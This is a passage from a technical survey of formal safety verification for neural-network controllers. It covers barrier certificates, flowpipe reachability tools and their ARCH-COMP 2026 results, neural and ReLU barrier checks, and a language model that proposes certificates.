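The public code by mxrush129 would allow a more informative comparison than SRLBC's table. It separately times training the controller, training B, generating counterexamples and checking B with sums of squares. SRLBC reports only a total, which does not show whether the 6,209 seconds for C12 went mostly into reinforcement learning or into the bilinear search that NBCRL replaces.

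Members of the group have extended the learned certificates to hybrid systems, which switch between several sets of equations. In *Polynomial Neural Barrier Certificate Synthesis of Hybrid Systems via Counterexample Guidance*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues again train a network that expands to a polynomial, so that a convex feasibility test can decide whether the polynomial is a certificate.

### Following all runs at once

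The main alternative to barrier certificates is reachability analysis, which ReachNN and POLAR-Express use. It encloses all states the system can occupy during a short interval, uses that enclosure as the starting set for the next interval, and continues to a chosen end time. The chain of enclosures is called a flowpipe. If the flowpipe never touches the unsafe set, the system is safe up to the end time.

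It is hard to keep the enclosures from growing. Suppose the one-neuron controller holds its input for 0.1 units of time, so that a run from x with input u arrives at 1.105x + 0.105u. For x in Θ, the network's output lies between −1.52 and 1.52. An analysis that uses only the intervals for x and u gives |x| ≤ 0.71 after one step and |x| ≤ 0.98 after two, which overlaps the unsafe set even though no run enters it. The enclosure is too large because it combines x = 0.5 with an input of +1.52, which the network returns only at x = −0.5.

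Linear bounds preserve the dependence of the control input on the state. On Θ, the network's output lies within 0.13 of −3.3x, so the new state lies within 0.014 of 0.758x, and |x| is at most 0.393 after one step. Tools such as CROWN compute such bounds for deep networks by linear bound propagation, which passes linear functions through the layers.

This small example proves safety for all time, because every run that starts in Θ stays in Θ for the next 0.1 units of time, and the same argument then applies to every later step. Any flowpipe that returns to its starting set gives the same guarantee. Yang and colleagues write that reachable-set methods can only deal with safety over a bounded time, but that only describes how people normally use them. For mechanical systems, Θ usually spreads into other positions and speeds before it contracts, so the engineer has to find a larger set that maps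 into itself, which can be as hard as finding a certificate.

### The 2026 competition

Developers of reachability tools compare them every year in ARCH-COMP, a competition with a category for neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same hardware. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach enclose the behaviour of a controller that reads the state at fixed intervals. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the input changes continuously. No tool that searches for barrier certificates took part.

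The table gives the time in seconds for some of the proofs:

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 412 | 135 | not proved |
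| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | not proved | no result | not proved |

CORA took 33 seconds on a 12-variable quadrotor and SRLBC took 15 hours on a 12-variable quadcopter, but these times are not directly comparable. SRLBC's time includes training the controller, and its certificate applies for unlimited time. CORA's run started with a finished controller and covered five seconds of flight. The models and the properties to be proved also differ.

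The size of the starting set matters as much as the number of variables. JuliaReach could not prove the quadrotor property for the full starting set, in which six variables range from −0.4 to 0.4. It succeeded in 10 seconds on a set with a trillionth of the volume, in which they range from −0.004 to 0.004. CORA's proof for a cart-pole controller covers 40% of the original range in each of four variables, or 2.6% of the volume. CROWN-Reach cut the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces and analysed each separately, which explains its long running time.

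Training can make a controller much faster to verify. The two navigation controllers are the same size and have the same task, to reach a goal without touching an obstacle. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other with an algorithm that updated the weights using whole sets of possible states instead of single points. CORA verified the second about 180 times faster. Huang and colleagues found a similar effect when they retrained a controller to have a smaller Lipschitz constant. Tools that may change the controller, such as SRLBC, therefore have an easier task than tools that must accept it as it is.

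Flowpipe tools can also show that a controller is unsafe, which a failed barrier search does not. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each found a violation for an aircraft model with 12 variables, in 2 to 7 seconds. CORA first simulates random runs. When one violates the specification, CORA computes a rigorous enclosure of that run, because a simulation alone contains numerical errors.

Some entries marked as proved cover an easier problem than the benchmark describes. In an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the pilot may respond to an advisory with any of several accelerations. CORA and CROWN-Reach checked two fixed rules for choosing the acceleration, and JuliaReach checked one. For an initial climb rate of −22.5, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove that the two aircraft stay more than 100 feet apart in altitude if the pilot always takes the middle acceleration. If the pilot always takes the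 worst one, both tools find a run in which the aircraft come closer than that. This run violates the specification, which requires the separation for every choice.

The result on the single-pendulum benchmark depends on whether control is sampled or continuous. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach prove that the pendulum enters the required range of angles in time if the controller updates its input every 0.05 seconds. With continuous updates, immrax finds a run that arrives too late. SRLBC also verifies the continuous loop, so its certificates apply to a digital controller only if the margin for held inputs is added. On attitude control, the results table says immrax found a violation, but the text describes a proof.

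Sasaki and colleagues note that none of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The set of solved problems is essentially unchanged from 2025. The main progress was in speed. The time JuliaReach needed for its hardest double-pendulum proof fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### Checking certificates that are neural networks

A barrier function can also be a neural network. A network can bend around an obstacle more easily than a quadratic can, but using one requires proving that it satisfies the barrier conditions. *Formal Synthesis of Barrier Certificates Using Fourier Kolmogorov-Arnold Network*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, presents KAN4BC, a tool that combines two ways of proving this. Its networks apply a trainable sum of sines and cosines to each connection between neurons.

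KAN4BC first uses the SMT solver dReal to search for a state that violates a condition. If dReal finds one, the tool adds that state and others near it to the training data and trains again. This loop may never end, so after a set number of rounds, such as ten, the tool instead uses a Lipschitz argument like the one for μ, in which a margin at every sample ensures that the conditions also hold between samples.

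Four samples are enough to verify the one-neuron certificate B = 0.6 − x². The system is safe if L_f B + B is positive throughout Ψ. This quantity is at least 0.87 at x = ±0.25 and ±0.75, and it changes by at most 2.1 per unit of x. Every state in Ψ is within 0.25 of a sample, so the quantity is at least 0.87 − 0.53 = 0.34 everywhere. The number of samples grows exponentially with dimension, as it does for μ. Zhang and colleagues note that the size of the dataset severely limits the Lipschitz method, while SMT solvers become inefficient in high dimensions.

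Vertovec and colleagues use linear bound propagation, which can replace the SMT solver and handles larger networks than exact solvers do. When the bounds on a region are inconclusive, the method splits the region. The regions must still cover the zero level set, so the number of state variables remains the main limit.

If B is a ReLU network, the check can be exact. On each region where the network is linear, the gradient of B is constant, so only the system's dynamics vary. For the one-neuron system, take

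B(x) = 0.7 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x),

which equals 0.7 − |x|. It is at least 0.2 on Θ and at most −0.2 on the unsafe set. At x = 0.7 its slope is −1 and the state moves inwards at 1.07, so B increases at a rate of 1.07, and by symmetry the same holds at −0.7. B has no derivative at x = 0, but it equals 0.7 there, so this does not matter.

With more variables, kinks can lie on the zero level set. At such a point, B has a different gradient on each side, and its rate of change along a run depends on which region the run enters. The ordinary barrier theorem assumes that B is differentiable, so it does not cover this case. Ren, Xue and colleagues use conditions designed for ReLU barrier functions, and their method can both prove true certificates and refute false ones without approximating B.

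### Describing the controller exactly

Sum-of-squares methods can also avoid μ if the controller consists of ReLU neurons. The equation y = max(0, z) holds exactly when

y ≥ 0, y − z ≥ 0 and y(y − z) = 0.

The last condition makes y equal to 0 or z, and the other two make it the larger of the two. These constraints are polynomial, so they can enter the barrier conditions with multipliers, as the descriptions of Θ and Ψ do. This encoding introduces no approximation error and doesn't require estimating a Lipschitz constant.

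Describing a ReLU network exactly adds one variable per neuron. For a network the size of the smallest controllers in SRLBC's benchmark table, with two state variables and 80 neurons, a derivative condition of degree 4 has a Gram matrix with 3,486 rows and 2.1 million coefficient equations. An ordinary solver cannot handle a problem that large. It becomes feasible only if the method exploits each neuron's connection to just one preceding layer, or if it uses weaker multipliers, which may make it miss certificates. Tanh and sigmoid neurons have no such exact description, so they still need an approximation.

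This approach and SRLBC's suit different kinds of network. The size of a Bernstein polynomial depends on the number of inputs, not neurons, so it suits a large network with few inputs, while the exact description suits a small network with many inputs.

### Certificates that also prove arrival

An ordinary barrier certificate can prove that a system stays safe, but not that it reaches its goal. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mandal, 2024) uses Lyapunov barrier certificates to prove both. Such a certificate is a function whose value is above a threshold in every unsafe state. Along each run, the value must start below that threshold and keep falling until the system reaches the goal.

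The one-neuron system, moved forward in steps of 0.1, illustrates this. Let the goal be |x| ≤ 0.1, and let V(x) = |x|. From any state in Θ outside the goal, V falls by at least 0.029 per step. V starts at no more than 0.5, so the system reaches the goal within 14 steps, and |x| stays at or below 0.5 on the way, well short of 0.9.

It can be difficult to find one function that decreases throughout a complicated manoeuvre, so Mandal's method allows a sequence of certificates. A filtering technique makes verified certificates easier to produce, and neural-network verifiers check them. The case study proves that a spacecraft controlled by deep reinforcement learning stays safe and reaches its target.

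### Generated certificates

The language model that Ren and Zhao trained to propose certificates had higher success rates than PENBMI in every dimension tested. Their comparison with FOSSIL 2.0, which trains neural certificates and checks them with an SMT solver, is closer:

| State variables | Language model: success, average time | FOSSIL 2.0: success, average time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6%, 0.5 s | 95.2%, 1.3 s |
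| 3 | 61.6%, 1.1 s | 73.9%, 4.1 s |
| 4 | 50.8%, 1.7 s | 41.7%, 17 s |
| 5 | 50.0%, 4.0 s | 24.3%, 35 s |

FOSSIL 2.0 solved more systems than the language model when there were two or three variables, and fewer when there were four or five. Ren and Zhao gave FOSSIL 2.0 an advantage by counting a system as solved if any of ten parameter settings worked, but the language model also had an advantage because the test systems came from the same generator as its training data.

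The language model took 1.8 seconds on average and PENBMI took 24.5, a 13-fold speedup. The largest speedup for any dimension was 22-fold, although the abstract claims several orders of magnitude over traditional numerical methods.

### Comparisons that nobody has made

The methods differ in what they prove, so their running times alone say little:

| Method | Time covered | Most state variables | Controller | Support for a positive answer |
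|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRLBC | unlimited, inside Ψ | 12 | 5 × 30 for up to nine variables | stated μ and unchecked solver output |
| nncontroller | unlimited, inside the domain | 5 | 1 × 5 in its own tests | SMT solver |
| ARCH-COMP tools | 0.4 to 40 s | 12 | up to 512 neurons | enclosure of all runs |
| FOSSIL 2.0, as tested by Ren and Zhao | unlimited, inside the domain | 5 | none | SMT solver |
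| Language model | unlimited, inside the domain | 5 | none | sum-of-squares solver |

Among the ARCH-COMP benchmarks, attitude control would be a natural one for comparing barrier certificates with flowpipes. It has six state variables, polynomial dynamics and a box of unsafe states, and its controller uses sigmoid neurons, as SRLBC's controllers do. Many of the other benchmarks require proving that a system reaches a goal, which a barrier certificate cannot do, and several have non-polynomial dynamics, with sines and cosines.

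The cruise-control benchmark is also polynomial. Two of its controller's five inputs are constants, so k̃ would need only three variables, although the system has six. A proof over unlimited time makes no sense here because the car in front brakes at a constant rate and, in the model, starts driving backwards after about 16 seconds. A barrier search would therefore have to treat time as an additional state with ṫ = 1 and cover only the required five seconds.

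Spacecraft docking would be the most interesting test, because no ARCH-COMP tool has solved it. The controller was trained by reinforcement learning, and the dynamics are linear. The permitted speed rises with distance from the target, so the safety condition contains square roots. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this nonlinear specification, but CORA's enclosure of the reachable states also grows uncontrollably over the 40-second horizon.

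A barrier search would avoid both problems. It does not follow sets through time, and it can represent the distance by an extra variable r with r ≥ 0 and r² = x² + y², where x and y are the spacecraft's coordinates. It can represent the speed in the same way. The difficulty would be μ, because the polynomial has to approximate a network with 512 neurons over a region more than 100 metres wide.
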